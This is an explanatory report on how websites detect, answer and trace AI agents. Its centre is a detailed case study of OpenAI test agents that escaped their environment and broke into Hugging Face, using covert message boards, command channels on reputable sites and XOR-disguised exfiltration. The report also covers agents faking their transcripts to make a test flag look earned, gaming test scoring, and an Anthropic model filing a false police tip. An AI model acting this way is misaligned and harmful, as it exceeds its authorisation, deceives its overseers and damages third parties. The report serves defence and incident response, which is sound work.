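| 50% | 4,995 | 15% |
| 100% | 9,990 | 8% |

In the 10% row, the correlation between the two detectors' false alarms is only about 0.09, yet precision is roughly half what it would be if the false alarms were independent. A site should therefore measure how often its signals occur together in traffic it knows to be harmless. Signals from different sources, such as a browser's fingerprint and an attempt to use a planted password, are more likely to be independent than two readings of the same browser.

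### Where to set the threshold

Most detectors produce a score, and the site chooses the threshold at which to act. A lower threshold catches more harmful sessions but also flags more harmless ones. The best threshold depends on what the site will do to the visitors it flags.

Let *W* be the cost of acting against a harmless visitor and *H* the harm avoided by acting against a harmful one. Acting is worthwhile if the probability that the visitor is harmful exceeds *W* / (*W* + *H*). Suppose wrongly blocking a customer costs the shop $50 and stopping a harmful session saves $200. Blocking is then worthwhile if the visitor is more than 20% likely to be harmful, so an alarm with 9% precision isn't enough to justify it. If showing a puzzle costs only $1 in lost business and prevents half the harm, it is worthwhile above about 1%.

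A site can also wait for more evidence. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* argues that acting on every signal is costly, while ignoring them makes the detector useless, and proposes "waiting-time policies" for deciding how to respond. Waiting works best when each new signal adds information. If a screen reader triggers the same alarm on every page, ten alarms are hardly more informative than one. Waiting is also risky when an intruder can copy a database within minutes.

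### Responses from mild to severe

| Response | Evidence that would justify it | Cost of a mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Log the session in more detail | Any unusual sign | Storage, staff time and some loss of privacy |
| Slow the visitor down | Many requests or repeated guesses | Delays, and perhaps a failed bulk download |
| Challenge the visitor with a puzzle | A weak sign of automation, such as an odd fingerprint | Annoyance for most people, but a barrier for some disabled visitors |
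| Limit the visitor to reading | Good evidence of unwanted automation on pages that accept posts or orders | A customer can't post or buy |
| Ask the account holder to confirm | An unusual action in a real account, such as a new delivery address | An interruption, and a habit of approving requests unread |
| Block the session or account | Several independent signals, or one clearly forbidden act | A lost customer, or a person cut off from a service |
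| Revoke a password, key or token | Strong evidence that someone has stolen it | Every legitimate program that uses it stops working |
| Report the activity | Saved records of a specific harmful act | A wasted investigation or a false accusation |

A site can combine these responses, for instance by blocking a session within seconds and deciding the next day whether to close the account. Automatic responses are safest when the site can easily reverse them. Revoking a key is a partial exception, because an intruder can use a stolen key long before anyone reviews the alarm. An attempt to use a planted key is a good trigger for an automatic block.

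Slowing visitors down would have helped the US Department of Education when agents flooded its civil-rights site with requests, but it would have done little for Canada's national archive, which received a few attack payloads among fairly light traffic. Restricting visitors to read-only access works only if the site's software enforces the restriction, which DseWiki's old software did not.

A confirmation request should go to a device that the agent doesn't control, such as the customer's phone. Otherwise, an agent working in the customer's browser could click "yes" itself.

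Akamai suggests charging agents for content instead of blocking them all. This suits a publisher that objects to losing revenue, but it wouldn't address false orders or stolen data. Akamai also warns publishers against relying on blocks aimed at declared AI bots, which mostly affect operators that identify their bots honestly. Among a group of publishers it studied, its advanced detection found eight times as much web scraping as traffic from declared AI bots.

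Often the best response doesn't require classifying the visitor. The town library, for example, can make its booking pages check who is logged in. That protects the bookings whether the visitor is a person, a script or an agent, and still lets in readers who are entitled to see them.

### Who bears the errors

The cost calculation above counts only the shop's losses. A customer who can't buy a concert ticket may lose more than the shop does, and a person locked out of a benefits website can't get those benefits anywhere else. An operator that counts only its own losses will therefore tend to block too readily.

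False alarms also affect some groups more than others. Suppose that 2% of the shop's harmless sessions come from people who use assistive software or privacy tools, and that these people receive half of the 9,990 false alarms. The detector then flags 25% of their sessions, even though its overall false-positive rate is 1%. It is also likely to flag the same people repeatedly, because they use the same software on every visit.

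Few studies have measured false-alarm rates for these groups. *FP-Inconsistent* reports a 3% rate, which would mean nearly 30,000 false alarms a day at the shop, but that rate was measured on students and is weak evidence about people who use screen readers. A site can start to collect the missing data by testing its detector with such users, and by showing blocked visitors a way to reach a person without passing the same test.

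Researchers also use automated browsers, for example to measure how websites treat their visitors. A site that blocks a web archive because agents have sent requests through it also stops the archive from preserving its pages. Wang and colleagues note that much AI traffic is harmless, such as searches and errands for users, so a site that welcomes customers' agents would refuse many requests unnecessarily if it blocked all agents.

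### Notices addressed to the agent

A site can put a message where a visiting agent is likely to read it, such as in a login banner, an API's error message or an error page. For example, when the library refuses a request for someone else's booking, its error page could read: "This is a live public service. You may not open other people's bookings. Please stop and tell the person you are working for." Such a notice takes little effort to add and does almost no harm to a person who sees it by mistake.

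The best evidence that notices can work comes from Anthropic's replays of the Claude Opus 4.7 incident. In those replays, a similar notice cut the share of runs with further action against the company by two-thirds, to about 23%. The replays covered only one model in one situation, and 23% is still high if an operator runs many copies. With ten independent copies, the chance that at least one would take further action against the company is about 93%.

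An agent may never see the notice if its harness passes on only part of the page. An agent that does see it may mistake it for part of an exercise, or for a trick like the hidden instructions on decoy servers. A plain statement that people can also see is less likely to look like an attack, but the agent may still give more weight to its user's instructions. Even an agent that recognises a system as real may carry on, as Anthropic's research model usually did in replays.

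Wang and colleagues cite earlier studies in which AI bots followed robots.txt only under some conditions or ignored it altogether. An attacker can also tell an agent to disregard any notice. The site therefore still needs access controls that work when the agent doesn't comply.

A notice can also go to the agent's user. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in September 2026, Amazon began showing a pop-up to people who sent Meta's new AI agent, Muse, to shop there. The pop-up warned that "continued access by an unauthorized AI agent" violated conditions that Amazon's customers had accepted. By then, Amazon had spent almost a year in court over whether it could use the law to keep out another company's agent.

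### Amazon's suit against Perplexity

Amazon tried several milder responses before it sued Perplexity over the shopping assistant in Perplexity's Comet browser. *Demand to Cease and Desist* (Kaba, 2025), a letter from Amazon's lawyer, gives Amazon's account. In early August 2025, Amazon asked Perplexity to identify the agent openly instead of presenting it as Google Chrome, and Perplexity refused. Amazon then put up a technical barrier, which PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace* dates to 19 August. Within 24 hours, Perplexity released a version of Comet that got past it. Amazon complained again in September, sent the letter on 31 October and sued in November.

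Amazon relied on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), a US law against hacking, and a similar Californian law. To win under the CFAA, Amazon had to show that Perplexity intentionally accessed its computers without authorisation, obtained information and caused at least $5,000 in losses within a year.

Amazon and Perplexity disagree about whose permission an agent needs. Amazon argues that a store may decide which agents to admit, even when a customer has sent them. It also says that Comet may miss the best price or delivery option, and that disguising the agent makes security risks harder to manage. Perplexity presents the dispute as one about customers' freedom to shop with their own assistants, and accused Amazon of "blocking user choice with litigious bullying" (Digital Commerce 360, 2025).

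An earlier decision supported Amazon's position. As Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) explains, the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled in 2016 that Facebook could revoke another company's access even though users had shared their passwords with that company. On 9 March 2026, a district judge applied similar reasoning to Comet. The judge found strong evidence that Perplexity entered customers' accounts with their permission but not Amazon's, and issued a preliminary injunction, a temporary order to stay out of those accounts while the case continued. The Ninth Circuit soon paused the order.

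On 4 August the Ninth Circuit cancelled it. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent 'Access' to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) explains that the decision depended on how Comet works. The assistant takes screenshots on the customer's computer and sends them to Perplexity, whose servers send back instructions. Only the customer's computer communicates with Amazon. The judges concluded that the customer, not Perplexity, was accessing Amazon's computers. *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (McCarthy, 2026) reports that they called the assistant "a tool, not a person". The judges also found Amazon's evidence of harm weak and worried that Amazon's reading of the law could make ordinary users criminally liable.

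EFF, a digital-rights group, welcomed the ruling because large companies often use the CFAA to intimidate developers of useful tools. Amazon had argued that the agent exists on Perplexity's system and does the sending and receiving, even if its requests pass through a customer's computer. When Amazon asked the court to reconsider, it also argued that site owners are best placed to guard against agents' "rogue actions and unintended consequences", according to MLex's *Amazon asks US appeals court to revisit case against Perplexity AI* (2026). The court denied the request on 10 September.

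The ruling concerns only a preliminary injunction, not the final outcome, and the judges left open claims based on contracts or other wrongs. They also said the CFAA might apply to a company whose agent is more autonomous or whose own servers contact the website. That could matter for Muse, which TechSpot's *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent* (2026) describes as running in Meta's cloud. A shop may see the same purchases whether an agent runs in the cloud or on a customer's computer, but the law may treat the developers differently. This gives developers a reason to run agents on customers' computers, where websites have more trouble recognising them.

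The case was still open in late September 2026. On 21 September, Amazon filed an amended complaint that accused Perplexity of misleading the appeals court. Constantin says both this complaint and the block on Muse rely on contract law instead of hacking law. Amazon's spokesperson compared shopping agents to food delivery apps, which need a restaurant's agreement before they take orders for it. Amazon also has a commercial interest in keeping shoppers on its own pages. TechSpot puts Amazon's advertising revenue at $68 billion in the previous year and reports that the company is also working to block agents from Google and OpenAI.

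The August ruling didn't require Amazon to admit any agent, and a footnote confirmed that Amazon could still regulate access through its terms of service. But those terms bind customers, so enforcing them could mean acting against the people who use an agent instead of the company that built it. Eric Goldman, who teaches internet law, warns in comments on McCarthy's article that people could accidentally get into serious legal trouble if every website set its own conditions for access. He also accepts that site owners need some legal way to keep out hostile visitors.

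The ruling offers less guidance about an agent that breaks into a website on its own initiative, because Comet's users had asked it to shop in their own accounts. A user who asks only for public statistics hasn't chosen to attack the site that holds them. If the agent is a tool, a court would still have to decide whether anyone intended the break-in.

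## A worked case: the intrusion at Hugging Face, July 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the platform for AI models and datasets, while taking a hacking test, although nobody had told them to break in. Hugging Face's staff saw a fast intruder working through public websites and a machine rented by someone else. They didn't learn that it was OpenAI's until a week after they had shut it out.

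### What Hugging Face could see

The intruder uploaded datasets that made Hugging Face's processing servers reveal their keys and then run the intruder's commands. It used stolen keys, some of which gave much wider access than they should have, to spread to several internal server clusters over a weekend.

Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), quoted at length in skybrian's *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*, reconstructs the attack from about 17,600 actions. The team sorted these into about 6,280 clusters of related actions. The actions took place over four and a half days, from 02:28 UTC on 9 July to 14:14 on 13 July, at an average of one every 22 seconds.

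| Day | Actions | Main activity |
|---|---|---|
| Thursday 9 July | 3,779 | Escaping from OpenAI's test environment and setting up a way to send commands |
| Friday 10 July | 1,135 | Looking for a way in |
| Saturday 11 July | 7,677 | Taking over servers and spreading |
| Sunday 12 July | 3,892 | Exploring the internal network with stolen credentials |
| Monday 13 July | 1,130 | Copying data out and cleaning up |

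These daily counts come from noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*. They add up to 17,613, which matches the total in Hugging Face's animated replay, *Anatomy of a frontier-lab agent intrusion*. About two-thirds of the actions took place on the Saturday and Sunday.

Hugging Face's team worked out most of this afterwards by matching their own logs with logs the intruder had left on another company's machine. The intruder spent only about two and a half days inside Hugging Face's systems, so most of the 4,914 actions from the first two days took place elsewhere, where Hugging Face's alarms could not have detected them.

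Most of the actions also failed, as Fortune (2026) reports. *Inside the HuggingFace AI Agent Intrusion (Part 2)*, Hatagale's post for the security company SecureLayer7, reports that only 56 of them, about 0.3%, copied data out. A failed request is usually just a mistake, so a monitoring tool that judges actions one at a time has little evidence of an attack in such a record. But Hatagale also describes a filter blocking an early attempt to make a server read credentials from an internal address of the cloud provider. An ordinary dataset has no reason to point to that address, so this one refusal would have justified an alarm.

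The data the intruder chose was a clue to its purpose. Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*, quotes the company's finding that the only customer content the intruder accessed was five datasets. Their names and files suggested a connection to ExploitGym and CyberGym, two tests of how well AI models can hack.

### Control traffic on reputable websites

An intruder who takes over a server needs a way to send it commands and collect the results. Many intruders rent a server for this, and defenders can block its address once somebody reports it. The agents instead used websites that programmers visit every day. noze lists text-sharing sites, file hosts, public datasets on Hugging Face itself, and a request-capture service, which records web requests for programmers to inspect. The agents used more than a hundred single-use addresses on that service alone. According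 to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, a script on the compromised servers fetched a file of commands from a public Hugging Face dataset every five seconds and uploaded the results to the same dataset.

A reputation filter rates a website by its history, so a site that has served honest programmers for years keeps its good rating when one visitor uses it to pass stolen keys. As noze points out, this traffic therefore sets off no reputation alarm. The dataset channel was even less conspicuous, because it connected Hugging Face's servers to Hugging Face's own website. Blocking any one site would have achieved little, because the agents used the same message format everywhere and could move to another site without changing their tools.

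A defender can instead check whether a particular machine has any reason to contact a site. A server that converts datasets rarely needs a text-sharing site, even a reputable one. Hatagale recommends blocking all outgoing connections except approved ones. That rule probably wouldn't have closed the dataset channel, since the servers needed access to Hugging Face's datasets. But anomaly detection could flag a server that fetches the same small file 720 times an hour, without inspecting the file's contents.

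### Secrets that a text search missed

After an intrusion, investigators have to find out which passwords and keys the intruder took so the company can replace them. They usually start by searching the logs for text that looks like a key. This works because many services give their keys a recognisable form, such as fixed opening letters.

The agents had compressed much of the data they stole, scrambled it with their own secret key and cut it into pieces. The scrambling method, XOR, combines each byte of the data with a byte of the key, and anyone with the key can reverse it. Until someone does, a search for the original opening letters will find nothing.

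A plain scan of the logs found only a quarter of the secrets that the team recovered after working out the key and the scheme used to disguise the data, according to noze. The team could get the key because the agents had leaked it in their own logs, Hatagale reports. The true number of secrets may be higher, since the team deciphered most but not all of the disguised data.

If Hugging Face had replaced only the keys that turned up in the first search, about three-quarters of the stolen secrets it eventually found would still have worked. The company also began replacing other credentials as a precaution. This is the safer course for any organisation in the same position, because a compromised server can leak every key stored on it, whether or not a readable copy appears in the logs.

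### A hijacked sandbox as the launch point

The agents ran the attack from a machine at Modal, a cloud company that runs its customers' code. One customer had published a CyberGym application that let anyone run programs in a sandbox (an isolated environment for untrusted code) without logging in. The agents took control of the application and used it as a relay. Hugging Face would have seen requests from a large cloud provider, and nothing in the address would have suggested OpenAI.

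Modal says that its platform and isolation "were not compromised in any way". This is consistent with OpenAI's account, which describes a weakness in the customer's application. The location of the weakness made no difference to Hugging Face, although it matters to Modal's other customers.

It was also hard for Modal and its customer to recognise the problem. Unusual programs are normal at a company that runs other people's code, and the application was meant to test hacking attempts. But the outgoing traffic should have stood out, because an application that checks answers to a test has no obvious reason to query outside services with other people's credentials or to post results on text-sharing sites. OpenAI lists both among the agents' uses of the machine, and its report mentions no alarm from Modal or the customer.

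The best evidence came from the hijacked sandbox that the agents used as a relay. Hugging Face's team retrieved some of the agents' logs from it while stopping the intrusion, and the 17,600-action record is based on those logs. Few victims will be able to get such logs, because a relay's owner may keep none or refuse to share them, and a careful intruder deletes its own.

The companies' records disagree about when the intruder had full control of the sandbox. According to Hugging Face's account, as reported by noze, the intruder was running commands with full control at 04:01 on 9 July. OpenAI puts the first "confirmed" full control at 11:34. Hugging Face's time is probably more accurate because the company worked from logs on the sandbox itself.

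### Two accounts of how Hugging Face noticed

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, credits AI with discovering the intrusion. The company uses language models to sort alerts from its monitoring tools, and says "the correlation of those signals" exposed the intrusion. Correlation here means connecting events that look minor on their own, such as an unusual file read and a new outgoing connection on the same server.

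The timeline of 27 July was less flattering, according to two summaries. Both say that several monitoring tools raised signals during the attack but that the alert's severity did not rise as it should have. noze says that nothing connected the signals during the attack, whereas Hatagale says that the AI system did connect them into a coherent warning but failed to mark it as critical or page the staff on call.

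Hatagale's version fits the company's first account better. That account says that correlating signals revealed the intrusion, and it lists a fix to how warnings reach people, so that a serious signal now "pages a responder in minutes, any day of the week". noze's version is still possible if the system connected the signals only after most of the damage was done. In either case, the first account leaves out that the tools had picked up signs of the attack before anyone responded properly.

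According to OpenAI's timeline, the agents first extracted a server's secrets at 04:38 on Saturday 11 July, and their last recorded action was almost 58 hours later. Neither summary gives the time of the first serious warning, so it is hard to tell how much difference the missed page made. It could have made a large difference, because the agents went from running commands on one server to administrator-level access in several clusters in under 13 hours. If a warning went unread from Saturday evening until Monday morning, staff would have seen it only after all the important steps had happened.

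Hugging Face does not compare the language models with ordinary detection rules, which might also have caught some of these steps. The case is therefore reasonable evidence that language models can help sort alerts, but not that they were necessary here.

### Analysing the attack with an open-weight model

Nobody could realistically read 17,600 actions by hand in time to be useful, so the team first turned to commercial models that run on their developers' servers. The models' safety measures blocked the work. The summaries name Claude Opus and Fable, both Anthropic models. To analyse an attack, investigators have to submit the attacker's real commands and malicious code, and the text a safety filter receives is much the same whether a victim or an attacker sends it.

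The team switched to GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai whose weights anyone can download and run. Agents built on it went through the log and rebuilt the timeline. They also listed the stolen credentials and extracted indicators of compromise, which are traces, such as addresses and file hashes, that other organisations can search for. Hugging Face says this took hours, whereas such work usually takes days. Because the model ran on the company's own machines, the analysis did not send any stolen passwords or attack data outside the company.

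Hugging Face advises other organisations to choose and test such a model before they need it. Companies without AI engineers or suitable hardware will find this harder. As Hugging Face notes, the advice doesn't imply that hosted models should drop their restrictions, because an attacker could pretend to be investigating an incident.

A model analysing an intrusion can misread a log or treat the intruding agent's fabrications as fact. A writer for the security-training organisation SANS, who helped write the Cloud Security Alliance's post-mortem, suggests that it is better to rebuild machines from known clean copies than to try to reconstruct an attack path that may be partly imaginary. Hugging Face rebuilt its compromised machines, so its recovery didn't depend on correctly reconstructing everything the agent did.

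Outsiders can check part of the reconstruction. The security company HiddenLayer's *Field Artifacts from the July 2026 Agent Intrusion* draws on more than 500 files that the agents left in public repositories. These files show what the agents stored there, but not what they did inside Hugging Face's private network.

### From disclosure to attribution

When Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion, it described the intruder as an autonomous agent system, apparently built on a harness for security research. It could not say whose system it was, and said it did not know which model was behind it. On 20 July, Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) still had no further details about the intruder.

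| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 13 July | Hugging Face cuts off the intruder's access |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion and says it has told law enforcement |
| 17 July | OpenAI asks Hugging Face, as a customer, whether the intrusion affected OpenAI's data |
| 19 July | A monitoring tool at OpenAI flags unusual activity in its research systems, and staff trace it to a hacking test |
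| 20 July | OpenAI finds Hugging Face credentials in files its agents had stored, and the two companies compare evidence |
| 21 July | OpenAI publicly acknowledges its agents' role |

Other agents set off the alert of 19 July by breaking into OpenAI's own research systems during later test runs. OpenAI says this second break-in played no part in the earlier intrusion at Hugging Face, but without it the company might have taken much longer to investigate.

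Three pieces of evidence joined the two investigations.

OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and asked Hugging Face to replace them, but it had already replaced two of them after the intrusion. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, identifies this as the moment OpenAI learned that it was responsible. The match was strong evidence of this but not proof, because the agents had posted stolen data in public places, where another thief could have found the same credentials.

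Hugging Face reported that it found the hostname of an OpenAI server during its own investigation. The server ran Artifactory, a program that OpenAI used to supply its agents with software packages. Someone could plant a false hostname, but few outsiders would know the name of a server on OpenAI's research network.

Both companies found the same account at a file-storage service, which OpenAI's report calls only "Organization 1". The agents had used the account to store attack files and stolen credentials. It belonged to an uninvolved user whose login details the agents had found online, so an investigator with only this clue might have suspected the wrong person.

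Each of these has an innocent or misleading explanation, but all three explanations are very unlikely to apply at once. OpenAI then confirmed the match from its own records.

Hugging Face already had two of the clues in its files when OpenAI called. OpenAI doesn't say when Hugging Face found the hostname or whether the hostname contained OpenAI's name, so it is hard to judge whether Hugging Face could have identified the source alone. Schneier thinks the result would have been "an international crisis" if the model had come from a Chinese company. A wrong guess could have had the same effect, so Hugging Face was right not to guess who was responsible before OpenAI called.

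Schneier also asks why nobody has charged OpenAI under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the law Amazon used against Perplexity. He compares the case to the Morris worm, an earlier experiment that escaped onto the internet.

### What OpenAI had already seen

OpenAI's report describes several earlier signs that its agents were getting out of their test environment. The agents were supposed to have no direct internet access and no contact with one another. They found that they could leave notes for each other in Artifactory and, later, send web requests through it.

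| Date | What OpenAI's staff or tools noticed | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | An internal team saw an agent using the improvised message board, and cases of forbidden internet access | The report describes no action at the time |
| 27 June | A security tool flagged scanning inside the research network, and responders traced it to an ExploitGym test that was using the message board | On-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop |
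| 5 July | After heavy agent traffic had made Artifactory unavailable, responders found an unauthorised account and signs of administrator-level access | Took Artifactory offline, rebuilt it and closed the weaknesses it had found |

Hacking tests resumed on 7 July. Just after midnight UTC on 8 July, agents were on the public internet again, and by that afternoon they had a new message board. This time they wrote their notes in folder names instead of in files.

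The decision of 27 June is the hardest to defend. The responders had correctly identified both the test and the message board, but they treated a real escape attempt as something to expect from a hacking test. A week later, the people in charge of incident response still didn't understand what the message board meant. OpenAI accepts that some of these signals could have led to an earlier response.

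Both companies therefore had much the same problem. Their tools raised genuine warnings, and nobody treated the warnings as urgent enough.

When a monitor flags dangerous behaviour, OpenAI now expects the staff it pages to pause the activity if they can't show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. That rule would probably have stopped the test of 27 June. OpenAI also says its current system for monitoring models' written reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face. That is plausible, because the agents often wrote openly about what they were doing, but OpenAI made this assessment after it knew what to look for.

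Agents had also left earlier traces on Hugging Face. On 26 May, they used access tokens that users had accidentally exposed online to create a repository and a simple web relay on the platform. This activity would have looked like the work of legitimate users. OpenAI has found no link between it and the July intrusion. In July, agents found 14 more working tokens in a public dataset on Hugging Face. The exposed tokens were easier to catch than the May activity, since a platform can search its own public files for tokens and cancel them before anyone else finds them.

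### Checking the accounts against the agents' transcripts

OpenAI let three researchers from METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study risks from AI, examine what the agents had written. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes their six days at OpenAI's offices, working with about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files from the message board. OpenAI didn't pay them, but it let them use its models for free for the analysis and could remove non-public information from the report.

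The researchers' evidence supports Hugging Face's account on two points that the company could observe directly. The transcripts show the agents losing access to Hugging Face's systems on 13 July, and activity on the message board peaked on 11 July, the busiest day in Hugging Face's record. The agreement makes both points somewhat more credible because Hugging Face worked from logs on a hijacked sandbox and the researchers worked from OpenAI's transcripts.

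On other points, the transcripts show how much a victim can't see. About 1,200 agents used the message board, and roughly 700 of them joined the attack. Hugging Face's timeline describes "an autonomous AI agent" that rebuilt its tools each time a short-lived sandbox started from scratch, but this apparent single intruder was largely a crowd of agents passing tools and stolen keys to one another.

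Another example is 12 July, when the number of actions halved. The researchers found that many agents' runs had ended at the same moment early that day, including those of all the main coordinators they identified, but they don't know why. The remaining agents had also found little that was useful to them. A defender who saw only the drop in activity might conclude that its countermeasures were working.

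Hugging Face had good but incomplete evidence of the intruder's motive. The five datasets suggested that the intruder wanted answers to the hacking tests, and Hatagale describes the attack as theft of an answer key. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents were more interested in how the test was scored. In each task, an agent had to obtain a hidden flag by exploiting a particular flaw. Some tasks were impossible, but the agents had worked out how to calculate the flags without exploiting anything. They believed that the scoring system would read their transcripts and disqualify them for this, so they looked for information about how it worked. As the researchers understand it, OpenAI's version of the test had no such check. Hugging Face could not have learned from its logs that the agents were trying to get around one.

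The developer's records can also be wrong. Some agents learned to run one command while their transcript showed another, to make a flag look honestly earned. At least 96 of the transcripts, or about 7%, contain such substitutions. All the substitutions the researchers saw were small tests, but they couldn't rule out better-hidden cases. The researchers also relied heavily on AI models to read the material, and they describe those models as often unreliable. A victim's own logs are therefore a useful check on a developer's account, because the agents couldn't change Hugging Face's logs by altering their transcripts at OpenAI.

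The investigation doesn't confirm everything in OpenAI's report. Its scope excluded OpenAI's own investigation, the extent of the damage and the events before 26 June, and the researchers hadn't seen OpenAI's report when they wrote theirs. OpenAI is still the main source for how it connected the two cases and what its staff noticed in May and June.

### How far one case can be generalised

This case shows that agents can take over much of a well-equipped AI company's infrastructure in a weekend while its monitoring tools are raising signals. A single case can't show how often such signals go unanswered elsewhere, or how many similar intrusions nobody has found.

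The case was also unusually favourable for attribution because Hugging Face recovered the intruder's logs, and OpenAI still had the agents' files and came forward within a day of connecting them to the intrusion. A criminal running a downloaded model won't alert the victim so that stolen keys can be replaced.

The scale was also unusual. Hundreds of agents, running with reduced safety restrictions, left far more evidence than one agent on a small task would. The methods that worked here, such as matching thousands of events across systems, may not detect an agent that sends only ten requests.

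Hatagale proposes that companies use the published record to replay the attack against their own detectors in a test system, noting the number of the action at which each one first fires. An alarm at action 5,000 would come at about the time the break-in began, while one at action 12,600 would come after the agents had spent a day spreading. The same detectors should also be run on ordinary dataset jobs, since a detector that fires on everything would also fire early in the replay. A detector that passes both tests has still been tested against only one intrusion, and the next intruder may use different websites, tools and hours.

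## How developers and affected parties find and inform each other

Hugging Face learned whose agents had attacked it because OpenAI got in touch and the two companies compared evidence. The people who run a town library's website or a hobbyist's wiki have no such contacts and may not know which AI company to ask. The developer may have a full transcript of what its agent did, but perhaps nobody has read it, and the owner of the affected website may not answer email.

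### What the receiving party can do

Suppose the library finds the twelve opened bookings in its log the next morning. It should first save a copy of the evidence, because many servers delete old logs after a few weeks and developers have often reported incidents months late. The copy should include the full log lines, the time zone, the headers and anything the visitor typed. It should also include the port number of each connection if the server records it, since several customers of one provider may share an IP address.

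The library can then look up the IP address in public registration records, which give the network's owner and usually an email address for complaints. In this case the owner is a cloud provider, which can match an IP address and an exact time to a customer but will rarely give a stranger the customer's name without a court order. The provider can pass on a message, so the library should ask it to. If the IP address belongs to a relay, such as a link scanner or a web archive, the library also has to write to the relay's operator, because the relay's records may be the only ones that show who sent the request.

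If anything suggests which company developed the agent, the library should contact that company too, but without accusing it, since agents sometimes misidentify themselves. The message should include something the developer can search for, such as the agent's remark that the group could also manage a Thursday if the larger room is free. The agent's transcript will probably contain that remark, and few other transcripts will, but it may not show the IP address its requests came from. Anthropic lists several channels for outsiders, including a public form for security vulnerabilities and a separate route for safety issues.

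Finally, the library can share indicators of compromise with other libraries that use the same booking software. It should first remove its readers' details and date every IP address, because cloud providers reassign addresses to other customers.

### How a developer finds the people affected

A developer that receives the library's message can search for one sentence. Without a complaint, it has to search broadly, and what it finds depends on which records it includes. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company's July search missed the January break-in because, for speed, the company had relied on an AI agent to do the searching. Staff came across the missing transcripts only in August, while collecting material to share with METR. By then the victim had gone at least six months without a warning.

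The much wider search that followed found nothing else as serious. Its first stage, a simple filter for traces such as public IP addresses, left only about 2% of the transcripts for Claude to review. Such a filter takes little compute, but it works only on transcripts the developer has kept.

After finding a suspicious run, the developer has to list the outside systems the agent acted on, work out which actions went too far, and identify the systems' owners. If the agent used a relay, the transcript is especially useful because it shows both the relay and the final target.

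Developers don't need to notify the owner of every public page an agent reads, because agents read millions of them and the notices would become spam. A reasonable rule would be to notify the owner if the agent obtained non-public data, changed or created anything, used somebody else's credentials, submitted false information or tried to break in. Failed attempts are included because they may point to a weakness that the next visitor will find. The list of recipients can still be long. In September 2026, OpenAI was still notifying parties that its models had affected in less significant ways, according to SiliconANGLE.

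### What a useful notice contains

Suppose agent.example, the imaginary company whose agent signed its request to the library, discovers that one of its agents also opened the twelve bookings. A useful notice would contain the following.

| Part | Example | What the library can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Summary and certainty | "One of our AI agents opened 12 booking pages without permission. Its transcript confirms this." | Decide how urgent the matter is |
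| Times | "14 May 2026, 10:02:11 to 10:03:40 UTC" | Find the log entries |
| Addresses | "192.0.2.17, with no relay. The browser identified itself as Chrome on Windows." | Search for other visits |
| Accounts and credentials | "The agent made one reservation, number 5520. It created no accounts and used no passwords." | Cancel the reservation; rule out a stolen password |
| Actions | "It changed the reservation number in the page address and read 12 bookings, listed below. It altered none of them." | Check the claim and repair the booking page |
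| Data | "The transcript contains 12 names and telephone numbers. Two employees have seen it." | Decide whether to warn readers, and ask for deletion |
| Present state | "We stopped the agent on 20 May and have blocked our agents from your booking pages." | Judge whether the danger has passed |
| Gaps | "We have searched our records for May only. We will write again by 12 June." | Check earlier logs itself |
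| Contact | "Case 4471. To check that this message is genuine, call the number on our website." | Verify the sender and ask questions |

An unexpected email saying that an AI has been inside the library's systems looks much like a scam, and a spam filter may treat it as one. The library should look up the developer's phone number itself rather than trust one in the message. If a developer can't reach the owner of an affected system, as happened to Anthropic at first in one of its July cases, it can try phoning or contact the website's hosting company or a national response team.

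The library should also compare the notice with its own log. During the attack on Hugging Face, some agents ran one command while their transcripts showed another, so a developer who relies on transcripts can send an inaccurate notice in good faith.

### The false tip in Philadelphia

An AI model submitted a false tip to the Philadelphia police's website for unsolved murders on 18 July 2026, and the message went to a spam folder (Wilson, 2026, *AI-generated homicide tip to Philadelphia police went to spam folder*). The model posed as someone with knowledge of a killing (*AI Agent Sends Fake Unsolved Homicide Tip to Philadelphia Police*, 2026). Anthropic told the police on 7 October that the model was one of its own (CBS News, *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"*).

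That October, Fortune reported that the police had called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable". The delay was closer to three months, at 81 days from the day of the tip. Police officials later met Anthropic's representatives.

Two days after telling the police, Anthropic published a report on this and similar behaviour in its tests and internal use. The report covers cases involving sensitive forms and restricted data, as well as cases in which Claude used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server or used link shorteners to get around limits on its page-fetching tool. Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state or local agencies. Anthropic notified each agency and briefed the White House.

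Anthropic says these cases had minimal effect and were much less serious than the break-ins it had reported earlier. In Philadelphia, the effect was minimal partly because the spam filter stopped the tip. If the tip had reached detectives, they might have spent days on a false lead while the transcript that could have corrected them sat unread at Anthropic.

### A wiki, a health portal and two tests

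The moderator of DseWiki, a German wiki that agents used as a message board, was the first to notice the agents but mistook their posts for spam. Addresses related to OpenAI visited the wiki on 21 June, but OpenAI confirmed that the agents were its own only after Reuters reported the story on 4 September, 75 days later. In *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*, Nolan (2026) recounts that unnamed employees told Reuters they had known for weeks and that executives had pressured them to keep quiet. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had pressured anyone, but did not say in its statement when it had learned of the activity.

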